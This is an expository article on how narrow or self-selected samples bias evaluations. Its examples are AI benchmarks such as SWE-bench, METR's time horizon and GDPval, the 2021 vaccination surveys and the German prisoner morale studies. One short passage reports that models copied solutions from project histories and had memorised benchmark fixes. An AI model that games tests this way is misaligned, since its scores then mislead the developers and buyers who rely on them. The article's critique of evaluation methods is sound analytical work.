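# Judging and correcting evaluation samples drawn from a narrow part of an operation

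## What a sample must share with the operation it describes

An evaluation sample is a set of cases that somebody examines to reach a conclusion about a larger set. For example, an army's intelligence branch questions a few hundred prisoners and reports on the morale of the whole enemy force, or an AI company grades a thousand answers from its model and publishes a failure rate for the product. Statisticians can safely reason from the part to the whole by drawing cases at random from everything the conclusion covers, but most evaluation samples are not drawn this way. Prisoners come from the places where units surrendered, and graded conversations often come from users who complained.

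AI developers often build tests from whatever data is readily available. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. They treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, developers took items only from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some of the items this way. They used some random sampling in 17.1%. Benchmark scores still matter outside research. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models fall under the systemic-risk rules of the European Union's AI Act.

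### The basic terms and a running example

The *target population* is every case the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. The *sampling frame* is the list or stream of cases the evaluator could have drawn the sample from, and the *slice* is the part of the target population that the frame covers. A *stratum* is a group of cases that share a recorded attribute, such as the type of task or the sector of the front. A *coverage gap* exists when the sample has no cases from a stratum in the target population.

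The running example is an invented AI assistant. Its developer wants to know how often the assistant will fail in its first month of release, so the target population is every conversation in that month. The sampling frame is the developer's stock of old test cases, a large share of which are programming tasks because a computer can check their answers easily. The strata are four types of task. In the last type, tool-using tasks, the assistant operates other software, such as a browser or a calendar.

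| Stratum | Share of traffic | Cases in the test | Share of the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 700 | 70% | 2% |
| Writing | 30% | 200 | 20% | 5% |
| Information questions | 40% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Tool-using tasks | 10% | 0 | 0% | unknown |

The slice covers at most the first three rows of the table, which account for 90% of the traffic, and the tool-using tasks are a coverage gap. The 1,000 cases included 14 failures in coding, 10 in writing and 10 in information questions, so the developer reports a failure rate of 3.4%.

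But users will not send 70% coding requests. If the developer weights the three known rates by each group's share of traffic, the average is (0.20 × 2% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.40 × 10%) / 0.90, or about 6.6%, nearly twice the reported figure. (This is called *post-stratification*.) Every answer in the test may have been graded correctly, and 3.4% is accurate for the test, but it is a poor estimate for the month.

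### Random error, and errors that do not shrink

A simple random sample gives every case in the target population the same chance of selection. Its failure rate still differs a little from the population's true rate by chance. The typical size of this difference, the *standard error*, is √(r(1−r)/n) for a true failure rate r and a sample of n cases, so making the sample four times as large halves it.

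If the 1,000 test cases had been a random sample of the traffic, the standard error would have been about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the usual 95% interval (roughly two standard errors either way) would have run from 2.3% to 4.5%. If the developer now ran 100,000 cases with the same mix of tasks and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 3.3% and 3.5%. The traffic-weighted rate of 6.6% is outside the first interval and, measured in standard errors, much further outside the second. The formula accounts only for chance in which cases are drawn, so it would give the same interval for any mix of tasks that produced 34 failures in 1,000.

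### Where the error comes from

A short piece of algebra separates the sources of the miss. For each stratum, let p be its share of the target population and q its share of the sample. Let r be its true failure rate, and s the rate among its sampled cases. The sample's overall rate is the sum of q × s over the strata, written Σqs, and the true overall rate is Σpr. Adding and subtracting Σqr changes nothing and lets one regroup the difference:

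Σqs − Σpr = (Σqr − Σpr) + (Σqs − Σqr)

sample rate − target rate = Σ(q − p)r + Σq(s − r)

The sum Σ(q − p)r is *composition bias*, which arises when the strata have different shares in the sample and in the target population and also have different failure rates. The sum Σq(s − r) is *selection within a stratum*, which arises when the sampled cases of a stratum differ from its other cases. A random sample also has small values of both sums, but these arise by chance, are as likely to be positive as negative, and shrink as the sample grows. Bias is the part that would recur with the same sign if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure.

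In the running example, if the test cases within each group are typical, s equals r and only composition bias remains. Coding then contributes (0.70 − 0.20) × 2, or +1.0 percentage point, to the bias. Writing contributes −0.5 and information questions −3.0. Information questions contribute the most because they have the highest known failure rate and are heavily underrepresented in the test.

The tool-using tasks stay in the sum although the test included none of them. Their q is zero, so they add nothing to the selection term, because there are no sampled cases whose rate could be wrong. They still contribute −p × r to the composition term, here −0.10 times an unknown failure rate. The total error is therefore −2.5 points minus a tenth of that rate. If the rate were 20%, 7.9% of all traffic would fail, and the reported 3.4% would be 4.5 points too low. The figure of 6.6% holds for all traffic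 only if tool-using tasks also fail at 6.6%. The test provides no evidence on whether they do, though arithmetic can still bound the error.

The calculation so far assumed that the test cases were typical. If the 100 information questions came from a quiz collection, with short and settled answers, and the questions real users ask fail at 14% instead of 10%, selection within this stratum adds 0.10 × (10 − 14), or −0.4 of a point, to the error. The effect is small only because the test had so few information questions. Once the developer averages by traffic shares, the stratum counts at 40%, and the same four-point gap lowers the estimated failure rate by 1.6 points. Bean and colleagues give a real example. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American competition that contestants sit without calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model's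 score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. A breakdown by type of task would not reveal the fault, since all of the questions are labelled "mathematics".

### Why size is no cure

The identity above requires strata. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found one that does without them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives every case in a population of N a marker R, equal to 1 if the case is among the n in the sample and 0 if it is not. The difference between the sample average and the population average is then exactly

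error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, over the whole population, between the marker and the outcome. It is positive if cases with high outcome values were more likely to enter the sample and negative if they were less likely to. The standard deviation of the outcome, σ, measures how much the outcome varies from case to case. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate r, it equals √(r(1−r)).

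The proof starts by writing the sample average as the average of R times the outcome, divided by the average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of R and the outcome, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). The error is therefore the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcome times √((1−f)/f), which equals √((N−n)/n). This holds however the cases entered the sample, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. A grader who passes wrong answers adds a separate error.

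Random sampling limits error by keeping ρ close to zero. In a simple random sample the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so with 100 million conversations ρ is typically around 0.0001, which is small enough to offset the large factor √((N − n)/n). Nothing ensures that ρ will be this small when the selection isn't randomised.

If a sample contains one million of 100 million conversations and the correlation is 0.005 in absolute value, the ratio (N − n)/n is 99. A random sample with the same expected squared error would have about 1/(99 × 0.005²) ≈ 404 cases. This is the *effective sample size* measured by squared error, though survey statisticians also use the term for precision alone. Meng does the same calculation for American voters. He bases the correlation on a large survey of the 2016 presidential election, from which he estimated a value of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting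 it.

Even a correlation of −0.005 between failing and being sampled can cause an error far larger than the margin of error. Suppose the true failure rate is 6.6%, and the sample includes 0.81% of the failing conversations and 1.01% of the others, which gives that correlation. Users who give up after a bad answer and never tick the box that permits use of their data could easily produce such a difference. The million sampled conversations would then show a failure rate of 5.4%, with a conventional margin of error of plus or minus 0.04 percentage points. The actual error would be 1.2 points, about thirty times the margin.

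Collecting more data may not reduce the error. Although √((N − n)/n) falls as n rises, ρ seldom stays constant. If failing conversations keep entering the sample at about four-fifths the rate of the others, ρ rises enough to offset that fall, and the error remains at 1.2 points whether the sample holds ten thousand conversations or ten million. The margin of error still shrinks, so a larger sample makes us more confident in the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

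Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, deliberately produced the effect in AI data. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which users had scored their satisfaction with every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, and computed estimates as though the draw had been random. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.029. The bias persisted as they added labels, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A method that supplements human grades with machine predictions for every case did not help, because it estimated the size of the prediction errors from the same skewed sample. The simulation demonstrates the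 mechanism, but because the researchers chose its strength, it does not establish how skewed any company's graded traffic is. They do note that conversations often reach a human grader through a complaint or a flag.

An evaluator also can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because every case in it has R = 1 and a correlation requires cases with both values of R. The sample provides only n and a rough estimate of σ, so the evaluator must get the other quantities from elsewhere.

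A sample's size does help when it covers almost the whole population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the smaller error unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large for the records as for the survey. At 50% coverage the factor drops to 13, which is no longer a comfortable margin for a population as large as the American electorate. The benefit depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, and a million conversations out of 100 million is only 1%.

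### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Evaluators rarely learn the true value afterwards. The American vaccination campaign was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses that states had administered. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with those counts. The error column shows how much each survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose in May 2021. The ranges allow for a 5% error in the CDC's count.

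| Survey | Responses | Sampling frame | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | households on the Census Bureau's address file with a known email address or mobile number | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | a panel that Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 (1 to 7) |

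The smallest survey came closest. Its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from that figure. Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey's effective sample size for April 2021, again measured by error, below 10. A miss of 17 points is about what one would expect from asking eight or nine random people a question that divides the population fairly evenly.

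Both terms of the error identity seem to have contributed. The Facebook survey's operators weighted answers by age, gender and state but not by education, and people without a college degree fell nearly 20 points short of their share of the population. These people were also less likely to be vaccinated, so their underrepresentation raised the estimate, which is composition bias. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, but its late May estimate was still more than ten points too high, so the people who answered probably differed from people of the same education and race who did not. The Bureau's frame may have contributed, since the Bureau had contact details for only about 81% of households on its file. Ipsos did more at this stage by giving panel members without a home connection a tablet and internet access.

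Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but object that they built it to detect changes and compare places, and that a bias that is constant over time or across states cancels out of such comparisons. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did on 27 March 2021, and tens of thousands in other weeks. They also point out that people can misreport their own vaccination, in which case ρ reflects misreporting as well as selection.

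The objection is right about the ranking of states. In the journal version, Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's in March but well by May. The objection is weaker on change over time, because the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the campaign as well as its extent. Still, an effective sample size applies to only one question, so data with an effective sample size below 10 for the national average can still be useful for ranking states.

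Later work in other countries suggests that the American case was not an exception. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. The larger, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and the smaller, with 2,700, by 14. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 German surveys differed from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59 by more than chance would explain. The median error was 9.8 points. Small surveys can also be far off, but they at least report wide margins of error.

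### When a narrow sample does no harm

A narrow sample is as good as a broad one if the outcome does not vary with whatever determined which cases were included. If the assistant failed 5% of the time in every type of task, Σ(q − p)r would be 5% times Σ(q − p), which is always zero because both sets of shares add up to one. Neither the 700 coding cases nor the missing tool-using tasks would then distort the estimate. Meng compares random sampling with stirring a pot of soup, after which one spoonful is enough whatever the size of the pot. A soup that tastes the same throughout does not need stirring. But a sample with a coverage gap cannot show that the failure rate is the same everywhere, so this has to be known beforehand.

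When two systems take the same skewed test, the skew cancels only if the gap between them is the same in every stratum, though people often assume that it cancels regardless. Suppose a second assistant fails in 1% of coding cases, 5% of writing cases and 14% of information questions. On the developer's test it fails 3.1% of the time, against 3.4% for the first, so it appears to be better. When the three covered groups are weighted by their traffic shares, it fails 8.1% of the time, against 6.6% for the first.

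A narrow sample is also harmless when the claim goes no further than the slice. "The assistant failed in 2% of our coding cases" is true whatever the traffic looks like, and "it fails in about 2% of coding requests" needs only the assumption that the 700 cases resemble other coding requests. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), a paper on comparisons between AI agents, limits its claims in the same way. Its benchmark results support exact descriptions of the named sets of agents it analysed, but they support claims about agents that developers have yet to submit only with a sampling frame or good grounds for treating those agents as interchangeable with the ones analysed.

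## Stating which population an AI test covers

Readers who see only "the assistant fails 3.4% of the time" cannot tell which part of the operation the figure covers, and they are likely to assume it covers whatever they plan to do with the assistant. Before choosing any test cases, the evaluator should therefore write down the population the result will cover, what counts as one case, the time period, and the version of the system.

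### Unit, period and version

The *unit* is whatever the average counts once, such as a conversation, a user, a task or an hour of work. People often leave it out, although it can change the answer a good deal. Suppose 1,000 people use the invented assistant in its first month, leaving aside tool-using tasks. 800 of them are occasional users who have two conversations each, and 9% of those conversations fail. The other 200 have twelve conversations each and have learned what to ask, so only 5% of theirs fail. The average failure rate is 6.6% if the unit is a conversation and 8.2% if it is a user.

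The occasional users have 1,600 conversations with 144 failures, and the regular users have 2,400 with 120. Together, 264 of 4,000 conversations fail, or 6.6%, the same rate found earlier by weighting the task types by traffic. If the developer instead averages the failure rates of individual users, the result is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 5%, or 8.2%. Occasional users are 80% of the users but have only 40% of the conversations, so the shares written as p in the error formula depend on whether the developer counts users or conversations. The developer could also measure the share of users who meet at least one failure. If failures occur independently, this is about 17% of the occasional users and 46% of the regular ones, or 23% overall.

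All three figures are correct. A manager budgeting for complaints needs the rate per conversation, while one who wants to know how well the assistant serves the average customer needs the rate per user.

Weighting by time can make an even larger difference. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. In the model, the spans represent gaps between questions that an AI system can answer, and errors are larger in longer gaps, so an average over gaps understates the error that users encounter. Similarly, if an office worker's day consists of ten six-minute tasks and one seven-hour task, an AI system that can do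 only the short tasks completes 10 of the 11 tasks but only one of the eight hours of work.

The period matters because users and their requests change. In the first month many people are only trying the assistant out, and those who stay may later bring it harder problems. The system version has to include the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, as well as the model's name, because test scores depend on both. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% on a coding test with Epoch's scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% on the same test with a different one.

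A claim that names its scope can fit into one sentence:

> During [period], [system version, with its tools and limits] failed in an estimated [rate] of [units] in [population], as judged by [criterion]. The estimate is based on [number] cases from [sampling frame], none of them from [coverage gaps].

For the running example, the developer could write: "We estimate that build 12 of the assistant will fail, by our graders' standard, in about 6.6% of conversations about coding, writing and information during its first month of release. The estimate is based on 1,000 stored test cases, weighted by expected traffic. None of the cases came from tool-using tasks." This forecast could be wrong, but anyone with access to the first month's traffic could check it. A more cautious developer could report only that build 12 failed in 3.4% of 1,000 stored cases, and that 70% of the 1,000 were coding tasks.

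### Twelve Python repositories

The name of SWE-bench, for years the standard test of AI programming, leaves out much about which tasks it covers. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep *repositories* (a project's code and its history), report problems as *issues*, and propose changes as *pull requests*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python repositories. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's automated tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, and dropped tasks with installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. An AI system receives the old code and the text of the issue, and it solves the task if the tests pass after its change.

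The filters let a computer grade the answers, but they also exclude pull requests without new tests and anything that never became a pull request, such as a discussion about how to design a feature. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the remaining tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain report that 87% of these 500 are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could do 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain attribute the high share of small fixes to the selection process, since a pull request that comes with its own tests is likely to be a small, isolated change.

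The 12 repositories also contribute very unequal numbers of tasks. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 of the 2,294 tasks under the web framework Django and 386 under the mathematics library SymPy, together 54% of the total. In the Verified subset, Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and the five largest repositories supply more than 80%. A 10-percentage-point improvement on Django alone would therefore raise the Verified score by almost 5 points, while the same improvement on one of the five smallest repositories would typically raise it by less than 0.2 points. Jimenez and colleagues found that success rates differed between repositories, with a similar pattern for every model they compared, so the shares affect the overall score.

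By early 2026 the best systems solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified. That result covers 500 issues, mostly small bug fixes, from 12 popular Python projects. Engineers selected the issues for clarity, and a solution counted if it passed the project's own tests.

### Other languages and private code

Several groups have since built the same kind of test from other code. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes results for 60 tasks in Python and 60 in Go, a language that companies often use for server software. All five models with results in both languages did worse in Go. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead varies who owns the code, with 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories and 276 tasks from 18 private repositories bought from startups.

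| Source | Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-rebench V2* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1% (Python) | 15.0% (Go) |
| *SWE-rebench V2* | GLM-4.7 | 27.2% (Python) | 17.2% (Go) |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% (public) | 15.7% (private) |
| Deng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% (public) | 9.1% (private) |

With only 60 tasks per language, the margins of error are wide. The difference for Claude Opus 4.5 is 21 points, plus or minus about 14, and the 10-point difference for GLM-4.7 could be chance. Whether the language itself is responsible is also unclear. In the public tasks of Deng and colleagues, most models did comparatively well in both Go and Python. The two results are compatible if the particular projects matter more than the language.

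*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a ByteDance test with 1,632 tasks in seven languages other than Python, takes 397 of its 428 Go tasks from one repository, GitHub's own command-line program. Its Go score is therefore almost entirely a score for that program, and the test is more concentrated within Go than SWE-bench is within Python. The two Python tests in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) draw on more projects, with 44 and 366 repositories. But a survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), lists a 2026 test of mobile programming whose 50 tasks all come from a single repository.

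The drop on private code is larger and more certain, provided that Deng and colleagues ran both sets with the same settings, as their general description of the method suggests. Models were probably trained on much of the public code and cannot have been trained on the startups' code, which may explain the drop. But the private tasks may also be harder or involve a different kind of software. Separating these explanations would require matching public and private tasks by size and type.

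The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 was also larger on the private tasks. They were less than a point apart on the public tasks, a difference easily explained by chance, but GPT-5 led by 6.6 points on the private ones. A buyer choosing between them for work on a company's own code would have learned little from the public result. The models tested are from 2025, so the table does not show how well current systems handle private code.

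### The status of SWE-bench in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks, so they must have been trained on those tasks. In terms of the error formula, this is selection within a stratum, because a model that has memorized the fix for an old Django bug will do better on that bug than on a new one.

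The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often because the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. This percentage also needs a scope statement, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks after its o3 model failed to solve them consistently, and faulty tasks are likely to be more common in such a group. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

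Tests can also pass changes that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked maintainers of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and found that many would not be merged (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). A reader who wants to know how much finished work a system delivers therefore needs to know how many of its changes maintainers would accept, rather than how many pass the tests. The same maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 issues, though the sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as 19%.

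OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation later in the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating in an audit that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

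Epoch AI still describes SWE-bench Verified on its website but labels it "Flawed". The older test still has some uses. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. Later audits weaken that argument for projects outside the models' training data, and it never covered other kinds of software work.

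### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the *time horizon*, a measure that people often cite as evidence about AI progress in general. It gives the length of task that an AI system completes with a certain probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled human needs, however long the AI system takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form, for a task that takes a human time t and a system with horizon h,

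log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR has used an average β of about 0.6, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks.

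The 50% combines the share of tasks GPT-5 can do with how reliably it does each one, which a user might want to separate. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular task can therefore learn a lot from a second attempt, which would not be true if every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success.

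METR assembled the tasks from three collections: HCAST, which supplies most of the longer ones; RE-Bench, which contains machine learning research problems; and a set of short software tasks. The tasks mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR published a revised suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of these 31 and estimated the length of the others.

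METR's revision of its task suite shows how much a result can depend on a population that nobody has defined exactly. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The horizon of leading models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite, and every 131 days on the new one. These figures are from January, before METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March. Some of the change came from new software for running the tests, but METR attributes most of it to the tasks and to chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

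METR's confidence intervals do not cover this source of error, because METR computes them by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and runs. They reflect only the chance variation from drawing tasks like these. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, the estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The suite also has few tasks at the upper end of its range, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

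METR says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI system can do every intellectual task that takes a human two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer, and someone familiar with the code would often need less time. The tasks are self-contained, with criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

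### Growth rates travel better than levels

METR compared software with other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) to see whether software is a special case. It used public scores from nine existing benchmarks, along with some information about how long the tasks take humans, and ran no new experiments. Where it had results for individual tasks or difficulty groups, it could fit both h and β. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6, as in its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

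Software, competition mathematics and science questions all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times between two and six months. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI system operates a computer through its screen or a web browser. These horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the others. The lag is consistent with the size of the gap, since a factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, which take about two years at four months each. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no meaningful horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly more difficult.

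On this evidence, software tasks are a reasonable indicator of how fast AI systems are improving at other intellectual tasks of the kind found in benchmarks, but a poor guide to how well they perform in another field. Someone who applied the software horizon to computer use in early 2025 would have expected success on tasks of an hour or more, but systems managed only tasks of a minute or two. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* makes the same point about the wider economy, where the horizon may vary by many orders of magnitude from task to task.

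Software tasks are stronger evidence when they are part of the target population. Programming and machine learning experiments make up a large part of AI research, so a test of whether AI systems could take over much of that work can use these tasks without having to argue that they resemble it. The match is still incomplete. METR points out that the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI systems acquire, and an average over tasks they are already good at provides little information about those skills.

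The nine benchmarks are a selected sample. People build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, and such tasks are also easy to train on. METR suspects that designers choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. The similar growth rates therefore describe a selected set of benchmarks. Self-driving was the only exception, and its growth was slower.

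### Tests built from a list of occupations

Another way to build a test is to start from a description of the economy and look for tasks that fit it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* this way, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of United States gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those they classed as mainly digital. They had a language model label each task on the government's list for every occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They ended up with 44 of the 831 occupations for which they had calculated total wages.

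Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a set of slides. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each. Experts compared the AI system's product with the human's, with neither labeled. On the 220 published tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

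This design has an advantage over SWE-bench because the list of occupations exists independently of the test, so anyone can see which occupations are missing and look up how large they are. It also covers fields where few people use AI yet, which a test drawn from live traffic would mostly miss. But the list is a sampling frame for occupations only. Recruited professionals wrote the tasks within each occupation, and although other experts rated how representative the tasks were, they are not a random sample of the occupation's work.

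Patwardhan and colleagues state that GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Each request comes with its full context and allows one attempt, whereas people at work often have to find out first what the task is. When the researchers removed some of the context, the models did worse. This difference, at least, makes the published rate too favourable to AI as an estimate for ordinary digital work.

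Using the same number of tasks for each occupation gives every occupation equal weight in the average, which doesn't match any real population. An occupation with three million workers counts as much as one with 300,000. If the AI system matched the professionals in 60% of tasks in the larger occupation and 30% in the smaller, the equal-weight average would be 45%, but weighting by the number of workers would give 57%. Equal weights would not distort the average if success were unrelated to the size of an occupation. The same problem applies to sectors, because one that barely passes the 5% threshold contributes about as many tasks as the largest.

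Equal numbers of tasks make sense for comparing occupations because they give each comparison a similar precision. That precision is low in the published subset. With five tasks per occupation, the standard error can be as high as about 22 percentage points if each task counts as a win or a loss, and grading the same five tasks more often does little to reduce it. Deng and colleagues limited each repository in SWE-Bench Pro to about 100 tasks for a related reason, which was to keep a model from gaining by being good at one project. The cap prevents any one project from making up as large a share of the test as Django did, but it does not make the mix of projects resemble that of the software industry.

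An evaluator who wants an average for the economy must choose whether to weight by workers, hours or wages. The choice can change the result, as the choice between counting users and counting conversations did for the assistant. GDPval includes an estimated completion time and a money value for every task, so some of the necessary data exist. SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, already reports results as the pay a model would have earned. METR found no significant correlation on SWE-Lancer between the price of a job and the success of OpenAI's o1 model, so counting jobs and counting dollars should give similar results for o1. This has to be checked again for each new system.

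Weighting by wages would also need a narrower total than the one Patwardhan and colleagues give. Their figure of $3 trillion a year is the total pay of everyone in the 44 occupations, including pay for meetings, phone calls, and the non-digital tasks that can make up as much as 40% of an occupation on the list. The self-contained computer tasks that GDPval samples account for only part of that sum, and GDPval's designers do not estimate how much.

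## How German prisoners entered the morale studies of 1944–45

GDPval drew on a government list of occupations, so its designers could see which ones they left out. In 1944, Allied intelligence officers wanted to know why German soldiers kept fighting, but they had no list of German soldiers to sample from and could question only the men their own side had captured. A soldier's opinion reached a questionnaire only if he served on a front where the Western Allies were fighting, was captured by them, survived, was interviewed and said what he really thought. Some kinds of soldier were more likely than others to meet each of these conditions.

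Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, based the most influential theory of German morale on such prisoners. The two sociologists, who had worked in Allied psychological warfare, argued that the *primary group*, the small circle of comrades and junior officers with whom a soldier lives and fights, held the German army together. A soldier went on fighting as long as this group gave him company, respect and a sense of strength. If the group broke up because its leaders died, its members lost touch, or food and medical care failed for long, he thought mainly about staying alive and soon stopped resisting. In their view, Nazi political convictions did very little to hold the army together, although they mattered to a "hard core" of fervent believers.

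The claim is about "the German Army" and specifies no front or period, but the evidence is narrower. It includes captured orders and German troop newspapers, though most of the evidence on motives comes from interviews, questionnaires and monthly polls of prisoners whom the Western Allies took in the last year of the war. A shortened version of the article reprinted by Schramm (1954) in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* gives several of the samples.

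| Date | Prisoners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | 634 | 5% worried about anything beyond personal or family problems; more than half thought Germany was losing or were unsure |
| October 1944 | 345 | 74% did not expect the Allies to take revenge on the German population |
| 15 December 1944 to 15 February 1945 | 377, in four samples | 59% to 76% remembered leaflets about good treatment or saving one's life by surrender; 4% to 8% remembered political attacks on German leaders |
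| Not given | 53 actual or potential deserters in the Mediterranean | one gave political reasons |

The September figure of 5% has a sampling margin of about two points either way. The smallest leaflet sample, of 60 men, has a margin of about 12 points. Neither margin accounts for differences between the prisoners and the men still fighting.

### From the front line to the questionnaire

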